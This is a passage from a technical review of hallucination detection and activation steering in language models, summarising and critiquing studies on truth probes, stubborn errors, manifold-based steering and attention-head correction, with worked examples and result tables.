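Γ had an AUC of 0.76 on TruthfulQA when the verified answers came from the same benchmark, but 0.47 and 0.51 when they came from two parts of HaluEval. So false answers differ from true ones inside the plausibility region, but detecting the difference requires verified answers to similar questions.

It's unclear whether Γ responds to truth or to wording. Marín suggests that in-domain benchmark scores reflect the way language models write when asked to fabricate. That can't be the whole explanation for TruthfulQA, because people wrote its false answers. In his test of type II errors, Γ had an AUC of 0.96 on 142 pairs, but a person wrote the false answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the correct ones, so Γ may partly be separating human writing from Claude's.

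Marín proposes using outside evidence to detect type III errors. If a document gives the correct deposit limit, the answer of $500,000 contradicts it and becomes a type I error. He detects type I errors by dividing the answer's angle from the question by its angle from the document. This ratio had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.82 on HaluEval with five encoders. It may not detect a wrong figure, because an encoder that puts the two deposit limits close together will put both at about the same angle from the document. Comparing the figures directly would be more reliable.

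### Confident errors that don't change

A model that is unsure of an answer often gives different ones when asked repeatedly. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, study errors that lack this sign of uncertainty. They define a stubborn hallucination as a wrong answer whose output probabilities hardly change when small random noise is added to the input embeddings. Well-known facts are stable in the same way, so stability can't distinguish them from stubborn hallucinations.

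They propose that the difference lies in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Changing the model's weights slightly should barely affect the loss for a fact learned from many contexts but raise it sharply for a memorised error. This curvature describes the loss as a function of the weights and is unrelated to the shape of *M*.

Their detector, EPGS, treats the model's answer as if it were correct and computes the gradient of the loss for the answer's main named entity. The gradient *g* is the vector that shows how the loss responds to changes in the last layer's weights. EPGS then adds noise to the input embeddings, computes a new gradient *g*′, and scores the answer as

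score = |*g*| × (1 − cosine of *g* and *g*′)

Higher scores suggest an error. If |*g*| is 2, a cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 0.2 and a cosine of 0.5 gives a score of 1.

Liew and colleagues isolated stubborn errors by sampling five answers to each question and keeping the questions whose answers agreed in meaning. The table gives AUCs on this subset. EigenScore measures how the model's hidden states vary. The fifth column gives the highest AUC among the six methods they compared with EPGS.

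| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | Best other method | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.671 | 0.687 | 0.698 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.600 | 0.622 | 0.737 |
| Llama-2-7B | NQ | 0.612 | 0.578 | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.669 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.586 | 0.664 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3-8B | NQ | 0.715 | 0.757 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

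EPGS has a clear advantage on SQuAD but a small one elsewhere. It is also less stable than Liew and colleagues suggest. In their results for Llama-2-7B on the full SQuAD set, the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80, although they say that changing the amount of noise affects performance by less than 2%.

The theory behind the score has a gap as well. The proof connecting input noise to curvature assumes that *g* is zero, which would make the score zero too. In practice, *g* tends to be small when the model gives its answer a high probability, so EPGS partly measures confidence. A direct estimate of curvature supports the theory better, as it was 2.5 times larger on average for stubborn errors than for facts. Liew and colleagues warn that rare facts may also depend on memorisation, so EPGS could flag them as errors.

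*The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, by Mao and colleagues, defines stubborn errors differently, as those whose hidden states settle too early in the layers. A model could give the same wrong answer every time without settling early, so the two definitions may cover different errors. The paper's detector, GHOST, feeds output probabilities and measurements of how hidden states change across layers into a nonlinear classifier. It mainly targets confused errors, where the internal processing is unstable, and uses early settling as an additional signal. Mao and colleagues report that it outperformed other detectors based on hidden states on four datasets, including RAGTruth and HaluEval. Neither study measured whether stubborn errors stay on *M*. Hidden states can settle unusually early even if each one is on the activation manifold of its layer.

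### Wrong answers from real associations

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that some wrong answers arise through the same process as correct ones. They turned facts from the database Wikidata into 12,293 prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and collected answers from LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens, such as "Barack Obama", and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Giving "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" as Obama's birthplace would be an associated error, because he lived and worked there. A guess about an obscure person's birthplace would usually be unassociated.

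The next table gives the AUC for separating each kind of error from correct answers. The probe reads the last layer's state at the end of the prompt. Page views are for the subject's Wikipedia article.

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
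| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. Associated errors overlap with correct answers partly because the researchers selected errors that depended on the subject as strongly as correct answers did. They acknowledge this selection effect for the attention measurements but found the same similarity when they corrupted the hidden states directly.

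Unassociated errors are easy to detect, but they may still lie on *M*, in one region of it. At layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B, their states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another, compared with about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors. Cheang and colleagues explain that these states contain little information about the subject, so they mostly reflect the wording that the prompts share. Page views alone did nearly as well as the probe in LLaMA, so the probe may largely be detecting obscure subjects.

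### Equal lengths and different directions

In a second paper, *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) looked at hidden states directly. He gave four models 300 queries, each followed by a correct or an incorrect token. In one query, an ambulance is responding to an emergency in the US, and the text ends with "Dial:". The correct token is 911 and the incorrect one is 999, the British number.

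At each layer, he subtracted the state for the query alone from the state after each answer. This gives two displacement vectors, one for the correct answer and one for the incorrect one. Their average lengths were within 3% of each other at the depths he lists, but their directions differed. About a third of the way through LLaMA-2-13B, the average cosine between them was 0.68. If both vectors have length *L*, the distance between the two answers' states is

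*L*√(2 − 2 × 0.68) = 0.8*L*

Both states then lie on a sphere around the query's state, so distance from the query can't distinguish them even though they are far from each other.

Marín infers that the states lie on an approximate hypersphere and that models encode correctness through rotation. The averages don't establish this, because individual pairs could differ in length by much more than 3%, and any two points at the same distance from a third lie on some sphere around it. Much of the divergence may also come from the words themselves, since two different words would produce different directions whether or not one was correct. In neutral queries, where the choice of token didn't depend on any fact, the cosine between the two answers' states in LLaMA-2-13B still fell to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for queries that required a specific fact.

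The "rejection" in the title also has a simpler explanation, which is that the intermediate states seem to favour whichever token the model has just read, correct or incorrect. Marín converted these states into token probabilities and compared the correct token with the incorrect one. After an incorrect token, the correct one's share fell to 8% in the two largest models, which he interprets as active suppression of the right answer. But after a correct token, its share rose to between 77% and 90%.

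The smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, showed none of these effects. The earlier paper *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) reports that a correct response influenced the final hidden state much more than a hallucinated one did. It compared whole responses rather than single tokens, so its result isn't directly comparable with Marín's.

### Ordinary states that a probe can separate

In Cho and colleagues' experiments, label-free measures hardly detected misconceptions, while trained probes detected them well. These results are compatible because the two kinds of detector measure different things. In the two-sheet model of truth, the Sydney error runs along *M* but is mostly perpendicular to *T*. Ordinary states vary along many coordinates, including truth, and training on labels lets the probe identify the truth coordinate.

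A probe may still miss some confident errors. The associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' study were much harder to detect than the misconceptions in Cho and colleagues' study, perhaps because Cheang and colleagues' probe read the state before the model answered. Cho and colleagues' probe read it after a prepared answer, when the state could encode how well the answer fits the question. The prepared answers may also have differed in wording. And if a model learned a falsehood exactly as it learned facts, its states may contain nothing a probe could use to tell them apart.

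### A true answer to the wrong question

Distance from *T* has the same limitation as distance from *M*. The Wellington sentence is true, so its state could be on *T* even when the sentence is a reply to the question about Australia, and a probe that responds only to truth should classify it as true.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They trained probes to judge 12 models' answers to questions from four datasets, then blocked attention from the key words of each question. If this changed the probe's judgment, they called the case question-anchored. Otherwise, they called it answer-anchored.

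Luo and colleagues then took correct answers and replaced the subject of each question with the subject of another. For example, a question about the capital of South Carolina might become one about the capital of Ohio, while the answer remained "Columbia". The probe's classification changed far more often in question-anchored cases. In answer-anchored cases, the probe usually still classified the answer as correct. Answer-anchored cases more often involved obscure subjects, and removing the question entirely hardly changed how the probe classified them.

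Some of this difference arises because the cases were grouped by their sensitivity to the question. A short answer such as "It is Columbia" also depends partly on the question for its meaning. When the question is about Ohio, the answer implies something false, so it is no longer a true statement given in answer to the wrong question.

*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* varies the correctness and relevance of synthetic answers separately, and finds that different geometric measures respond to different kinds of hallucination. It does not test truth probes. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, induced several kinds of error in GPT-2, including "wrong-well" errors, in which the model settles on content that is coherent but belongs to another context. Wrong-well errors and errors that drift towards the centre of the space were distinguishable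 in at most three of 20 runs. The samples were small, and the test compared errors with each other rather than with correct answers.

None of these studies tests a truth probe on questions paired with true, full-sentence answers to other questions. In a simple experiment, a researcher could train a probe on true and false statements, then test it on such pairs. If the probe detects only truth, it should score these answers as highly as the right ones. A second probe, trained on matched and mismatched pairs in which every answer is true, could test whether the hidden state also encodes the mismatch.

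## Moving a wrong state back: steering and projection

Repairing a detected error means replacing the hidden state *h* with a new state *h*′ that is closer to the target state *h\**. Methods differ mainly in how they choose the direction and distance of this move.

### Three edits

The simplest edit adds the same vector *v* to every state, with a strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes the dominant version, difference in means, in which *v* is the average state for the wanted behaviour minus the average for the unwanted one. Cho and colleagues made this kind of edit when they steered along the correctness direction.

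*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that adding a fixed steering vector shifts behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. The paper measures how sharply a behavioural loss curves as the steering vector changes. This curvature is a property of the loss, not of the activation manifold *M*. Steering along the directions where the loss curves most sharply reversed the intended behaviour 53% to 100% of the time, depending on the condition. Removing those directions from a steering vector typically shortened it by less than 3% but cut the curvature along it by a median factor of four.

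Another edit shrinks the part of the state that lies in a chosen flat subspace. If *P* is the projector onto the subspace,

*h*′ = *h* − β*Ph*

Setting β = 1 removes the component, and a smaller β leaves some of it. Dynamic Contextual Orthogonalization applies a similar operation to the outputs of attention heads.

The last edit moves the state along a fitted curve. Let *s*(*u*) be the point on the curve at coordinate *u*, and let *u*(*h*) be the coordinate that a trained encoder assigns to the state. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on image generators, uses the formula

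*h*′ = *h* + *s*(*u*(*h*) + α) − *s*(*u*(*h*))

If the curve is a straight line, *s*(*u*) = *c* + *uv*, the formula reduces to adding α*v*. On a bent curve, the added vector depends on the starting point. For example, a quarter turn on the unit circle adds (−1, 1) to move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but adds (−1, −1) to move from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). Adding (−1, 1) again at (0, 1) would instead lead to (−1, 2), which is 1.24 away from the circle.

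This formula preserves any offset from the curve. It takes (1.1, 0) to (0.1, 1), so an offset that starts perpendicular to the circle ends up parallel to it.

### When removing a component helps

*Mitigating Manifold Departure* gives an exact condition for the second edit. The researchers wanted to stop models that take images from describing objects that aren't there. They attribute this error partly to language habits, such as calling a banana yellow when the picture shows a blue one. To find these habits, they ran 50 prompts with an empty image and kept the five directions in which the final states varied most. The resulting subspace is neither *M* nor the accurate set *T*.

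Write *p* = *Ph* for the state's component in the subspace and *e* = *h* − *h\** for the error. After the edit, the squared distance to the target is

|*e* − β*p*|² = |*e*|² − 2β(*e* · *p*) + β²|*p*|²

This is smaller than |*e*|² when the last two terms add up to less than zero, which for positive β means

0 < β < 2(*e* · *p*) / |*p*|²

A suitable β exists only if *e* · *p* is positive, so the error has to point partly along the component that the edit removes. The best step is halfway along the allowed range:

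β\* = (*e* · *p*) / |*p*|²

It reduces the squared distance by (*e* · *p*)²/|*p*|². If θ is the angle between *e* and *p*, a fraction sin²θ of the squared error remains.

For example, let the subspace consist of the first two of three coordinates, with *h* = (4, 3, 2) and *h\** = (3, 1, 1). Then *p* = (4, 3, 0), *e* = (1, 2, 1), *e* · *p* = 10 and |*p*|² = 25. The best β is 0.4, and any β between 0 and 0.8 helps. The best step moves the state to (2.4, 1.8, 2) and reduces its distance from the target from 2.45 to 1.41. Removing the whole component moves it to (0, 0, 2) and increases the distance to 3.32. If the target were (5, 5, 1) instead, *e* · *p* would be −10, and the same step with β = 0.4 would increase the distance from 2.45 to 4.24. Since *h* and *p* are the same for both targets, we cannot tell from them whether the edit will help.

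The condition therefore involves the unknown error, and *Mitigating Manifold Departure* acknowledges that the target isn't available while the model is answering. Its method, MGAP, sets the step by

β = α tanh(λ*H*) (1 − cosine of *h* and *p*)

where *H* is the entropy of the next-token probabilities and α and λ are constants. The paper treats the last factor as a measure of conflict between language habits and the image. But *p* is a projection of *h*, so the cosine is just |*p*|/|*h*|, and the factor is large whenever the state has a small component in the subspace. In the example it is 0.07, which keeps β below 0.07α although the best value is 0.4. The entropy factor is close to zero when the model is confident, so MGAP barely changes the state behind a confident mistake.

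MGAP still raised accuracy on the hardest part of POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, from 80.2% to 84.6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 80.0% to 83.1% in Qwen3-VL-8B. It also cut the share of captions that mentioned an absent object, from 47.4% to 26.2% in LLaVA and from 33.6% to 26.8% in Qwen3-VL. For Qwen3-VL, precision rose but the F1 score, which also counts missed objects, fell from 67.7 to 66.2, so its captions left out more of the objects that were present. The gains in accuracy and the drop in false mentions suggest that the removed component often points the right way, but the paper doesn't measure *e* · *p*.

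It measures departures from *M* using a bank of saved states. Without any edit, 150 of 3,000 LLaVA states counted as off the manifold. Visual contrastive decoding, which pushes the state away from the one for a distorted image, raised the count to all 3,000 at its highest strength. MGAP at the same nominal strength raised it to 402. Part of the difference comes from step size. MGAP can't move a state by more than α|*h*|/4, because the product of |*p*|/|*h*| and 1 − |*p*|/|*h*| is at most a quarter.

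### Steering through weekdays, months, letters and ages

Goodfire's car in a valley comes from a larger set of experiments on the third edit. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They fitted one curve to the model's hidden states and another to its output probabilities, then tested whether moving the hidden state along the first curve moves the output probabilities along the second.

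To fit the first curve, Wurgaft and colleagues took the last token's state at layer 28 and kept the 64 directions with the most variance. They averaged the states of all prompts with the same correct answer, such as Friday, and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages. The curve is a loop for weekdays and months and has two ends for letters and ages. They call it an activation manifold, but it describes one concept in one task, so it is a small part of *M*.

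Each point on the second curve, the behaviour curve, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged these lists by correct answer and took square roots, which places each average on a sphere. The straight-line distance between two of these points is proportional to a standard distance between probability distributions. They then fitted a spline to the points on the sphere to get the curve. For weekdays it is also a loop, because the model gives most of its remaining probability to the days next to the correct one.

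They compared two routes between a starting state *h*₀ and an end state *h*₁, with *t* running from 0 to 1:

straight route: (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *th*₁

curved route: *s*((1 − *t*)*u*₀ + *tu*₁)

Here *u*₀ and *u*₁ are the coordinates of the two states on the first curve. They put the state at each of 50 points along each route into the model and recorded the output probabilities. On the curved route from Monday to Thursday, for example, probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday, then to Thursday. On straight routes it often jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of these routes unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single answer.

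For example, if the seven days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Tuesday would be 0.10 inside the circle, and the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be 0.78 inside it. A straight step therefore stays close to the curve only over short distances.

The correlations in the table measure how well distances between hidden states match distances along the behaviour curve. The departure scores add up the outputs' distances from the behaviour curve during steering. The distance between two lists of probabilities *p* and *q* is −log Σ √(*pᵢqᵢ*), which is zero when the lists are identical.

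| Task | Prompts | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, curved route | Departure, straight route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 84 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 48 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The departure scores were 2.6 to 3.0 times higher on the straight route. Their absolute size is harder to interpret. Wurgaft and colleagues define the score as an average over the route, but an average of 5.21 would mean almost no overlap with normal outputs, so the figures are more likely totals over the 50 points.

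They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the behaviour curve and searching for hidden states that would produce it. In three tasks, the fitted activation curve explained 75% to 78% of the variation in the states they found, compared with 23% to 42% for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%. The search covered only 32 of the 64 directions used for fitting, so it couldn't have found a very different solution outside those 32.

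The results extend to two dimensions. When the researchers assigned ordinary nouns to the squares of a five-by-five grid and prompted the model with a random walk through the grid, the hidden states formed a curved sheet. Steering along one of the sheet's coordinates moved the predicted position up or down the grid with little sideways movement.

Both routes begin and end at the same states and differ only in between. A researcher who already knows the right end state can reach it by either route or, more simply, put that state directly into the model. The curved route is useful for partial steps, such as slightly raising a predicted age.

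Wurgaft and colleagues needed the correct answers to compute the averages, and the order of the letters and ages to draw the curves. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) learns the surface without labelled averages and computes shortest paths over it. The method reliably reached the intended answer in four arithmetic tasks, but its paths were more natural than other methods' paths only when there were few possible answers.

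### Steering a belief about a list of numbers

The weekday tasks each have one correct answer. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a task with two quantities, the mean and standard deviation of a distribution, which makes side effects easy to see. They gave Llama 3.2 a list of whole numbers between 0 and 999 drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, though the prompt never mentioned it.

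At layer 14, the states for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth, strongly curved line when the standard deviation stayed at 100. The states for different standard deviations formed another line, roughly at right angles to the first.

Sarfati and colleagues then tried to raise the mean from 300 to 500 without changing the standard deviation. For the straight edit, they added half the difference between the average states for 700 and 300. The mean moved to 500, but the standard deviation grew well beyond 100. Moving the state along a spline through the averages changed the mean and kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

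They describe the straight edit as pushing states off the manifold, but the wider spread shows only that the states left the curve for a standard deviation of 100. Ordinary input can also produce a wide spread. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's output mean adjusted quickly, but its standard deviation rose and took about 300 tokens to recover. The states during this recovery belong to *M*. Measuring the distance from the steered states to these recovery states would show whether the straight edit moves states off *M* or only to another part of it.

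The experiment also shows that being able to read a quantity accurately doesn't mean being able to change it in isolation. Linear probes identified the mean with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, but steering along the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300 also changed the spread. Letting the probe direction vary with the mean kept the spread steady, but only for means between 300 and 500.

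Sarfati and colleagues added the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new standard deviation, but the result didn't match the real states for that combination. The two-sheet model of truth makes a similar assumption, that content and truth value make separate contributions that add up. If they interact as the mean and standard deviation do here, the vector that turns a false state into a true one would depend on the content.

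An independent reproduction with the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 confirmed the curves, the slow recovery of the spread and the advantage of curved steering. It also confirmed that adding the two shifts fails, and that the mismatches are largest far from the reference point. Even with the original code, however, the similarity between trained probe vectors and vectors interpolated from their neighbours was lower than the paper reports. A reported drop in the dimension of the probe directions at the last layer disappeared under a different training algorithm, so it may come from how the probes were trained. Neither problem affects the main steering result.

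### Correcting attention heads during reasoning

Unlike weekdays and means, mistakes in reasoning have no known geometry. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) therefore learn a subspace from right and wrong solutions to the same problems. Their method, MAGS, applies a form of the second edit to the outputs of individual attention heads.

To build the subspace, they sampled up to eight solutions to each problem and kept the problems with at least one correct and one incorrect final answer. For each head and each problem, they took the difference between the head's average output over all tokens of the correct solutions and its average over those of the incorrect ones. The main directions of these differences span the head's error subspace, with projector *P*.

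Let *a* be the head's output at the current token and μ its average over all correct solutions. MAGS computes

*d* = |*P*(*a* − μ)|²

If *d* exceeds a threshold, MAGS replaces the output with

*a*′ = *a* − α*P*(*a* − μ)

At full strength (α = 1), this sets the output's coordinates in the error subspace to their average over correct solutions and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. MGAP instead shrinks its component towards zero.

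In Li and colleagues' formula, only the error subspace has few dimensions, although they describe the correction as a return to a low-dimensional correctness manifold. The corrected outputs lie in the flat set of all outputs with average values in the error directions. This set differs from *T* because an output can have those values and still lead to a wrong answer.

Nor is μ specific to the problem at hand. Let *a\** be the output that would lead to the right answer. At full strength, the correction reduces the error only if

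|*P*(μ − *a\**)| < |*P*(*a* − *a\**)|

Suppose there is one error direction, with μ at 0 and *a* at 3. The correction moves *a* to 0. If *a\** is at 0.5, this reduces the error from 2.5 to 0.5, but if *a\** is at 2, it increases the error from 1 to 2. Whether the correction helps therefore depends on the target *a\**, which is unknown.

The threshold is a chosen percentile of *d* in correct solutions, so MAGS also changes a fixed share of the steps in those solutions. At the 95th percentile, for example, it would change about one step in 20 for each head.

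The table shows the percentage of problems solved. MATH-500 and GSM8K test math, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming. "Best other" is the highest score achieved by contrastive decoding or either of two methods that apply fixed steering to heads or layers.

| Benchmark | Problems | Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | Llama, MAGS | Llama, best other | Gemma-4-E4B, unsteered | Gemma, MAGS | Gemma, best other |
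|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 47.8 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 56.1 | 60.4 | 59.1 | 56.0 | 60.4 | 51.8 |
| MBPP | 427 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 55.5 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 59.3 |

MAGS improved on the unsteered model in all eight comparisons, but most of the gains were small. With MAGS, Llama solved 26 more problems on MATH-500, nine more on GSM8K, seven more on HumanEval and five more on MBPP. Gemma's 95% confidence intervals with and without MAGS overlap on every benchmark. This overlap doesn't rule out a real effect. Both versions answered the same problems, so a test that compared them problem by problem would be more sensitive than comparing intervals.

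The largest gain also depends on the settings. Li and colleagues tried six combinations of strength and number of heads on MATH-500. The two at full strength gave 53.0% accuracy, and the other four gave between 49.2% and 50.2%. The headline figure is the best of the six, chosen on the same problems used to report it, so it is probably somewhat too high. The scores for the two fixed steering methods are also the best of several settings, but these methods were more sensitive to the choice, with accuracy as low as 21% at some settings.

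The results support correcting heads selectively, but they don't isolate the effect of the learned subspace. A control could use the same trigger but replace the error subspace with a random one of the same size.

### From quantities to facts

The clearest evidence for steering along a curve comes from tasks involving quantities with a known order, where the coordinate on the curve is the quantity and the researcher chooses the destination. Wurgaft and colleagues say that abstract concepts such as refusal and sycophancy remain untested, and Sarfati and colleagues limit their claims to numerical settings. MAGS deals with correctness in mathematics and programming, but its subspace is flat. MGAP comes closer to factual accuracy, though its facts are about objects in a picture.

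None of these studies both fitted a curved surface to *T* and steered a language model towards factual answers. Curvature may not matter much for this. Cho and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers differ mainly by a shift between their averages, so a straight step may be enough to move from one to the other. Their fixed vector changed error rates on TruthfulQA, but only modestly.

Curved steering might help more when one method has to work across subjects. If the truth direction for medicine differs from the one for geography, a single vector can't be right for both, but curved steering lets the vector change with the state's position. This would require labelled examples from both subjects and a surface that covers them both.

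### On the surface but in the wrong place

Staying on *M* doesn't ensure that an edited state reaches *h\**. Suppose a model has to name the day four days after Monday, and its state is at Thursday on the weekday curve. Moving the state one day forward along the curve gives the right answer, Friday, but moving it one day back along the curve gives Wednesday, which is further off.

In general, moving from the current state *s*(*u*) to the target *s*(*u\**) requires changing the coordinate by *u\** − *u*. The surface supplies the map *s* but not the target coordinate *u\**. MEND's correction of world models has the same limit. For weekdays, a program could compute *u\** from the question, but it would already have the answer. For a fact, *u\** could come from a reference document.

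Labels offer a partial way around this problem. A program could move through the states on *M* that correspond to different answers, score each with a truth probe, and keep the one with the highest score. Because the probe would only rank states, this method would avoid the side effects that Sarfati and colleagues saw when they steered along probe directions. The search would have to hold the question fixed, because otherwise it could turn a false statement about Australia's capital into a true one about New Zealand's. It would also miss any errors the probe misses, including those that Cheang and colleagues traced to real associations with the subject.
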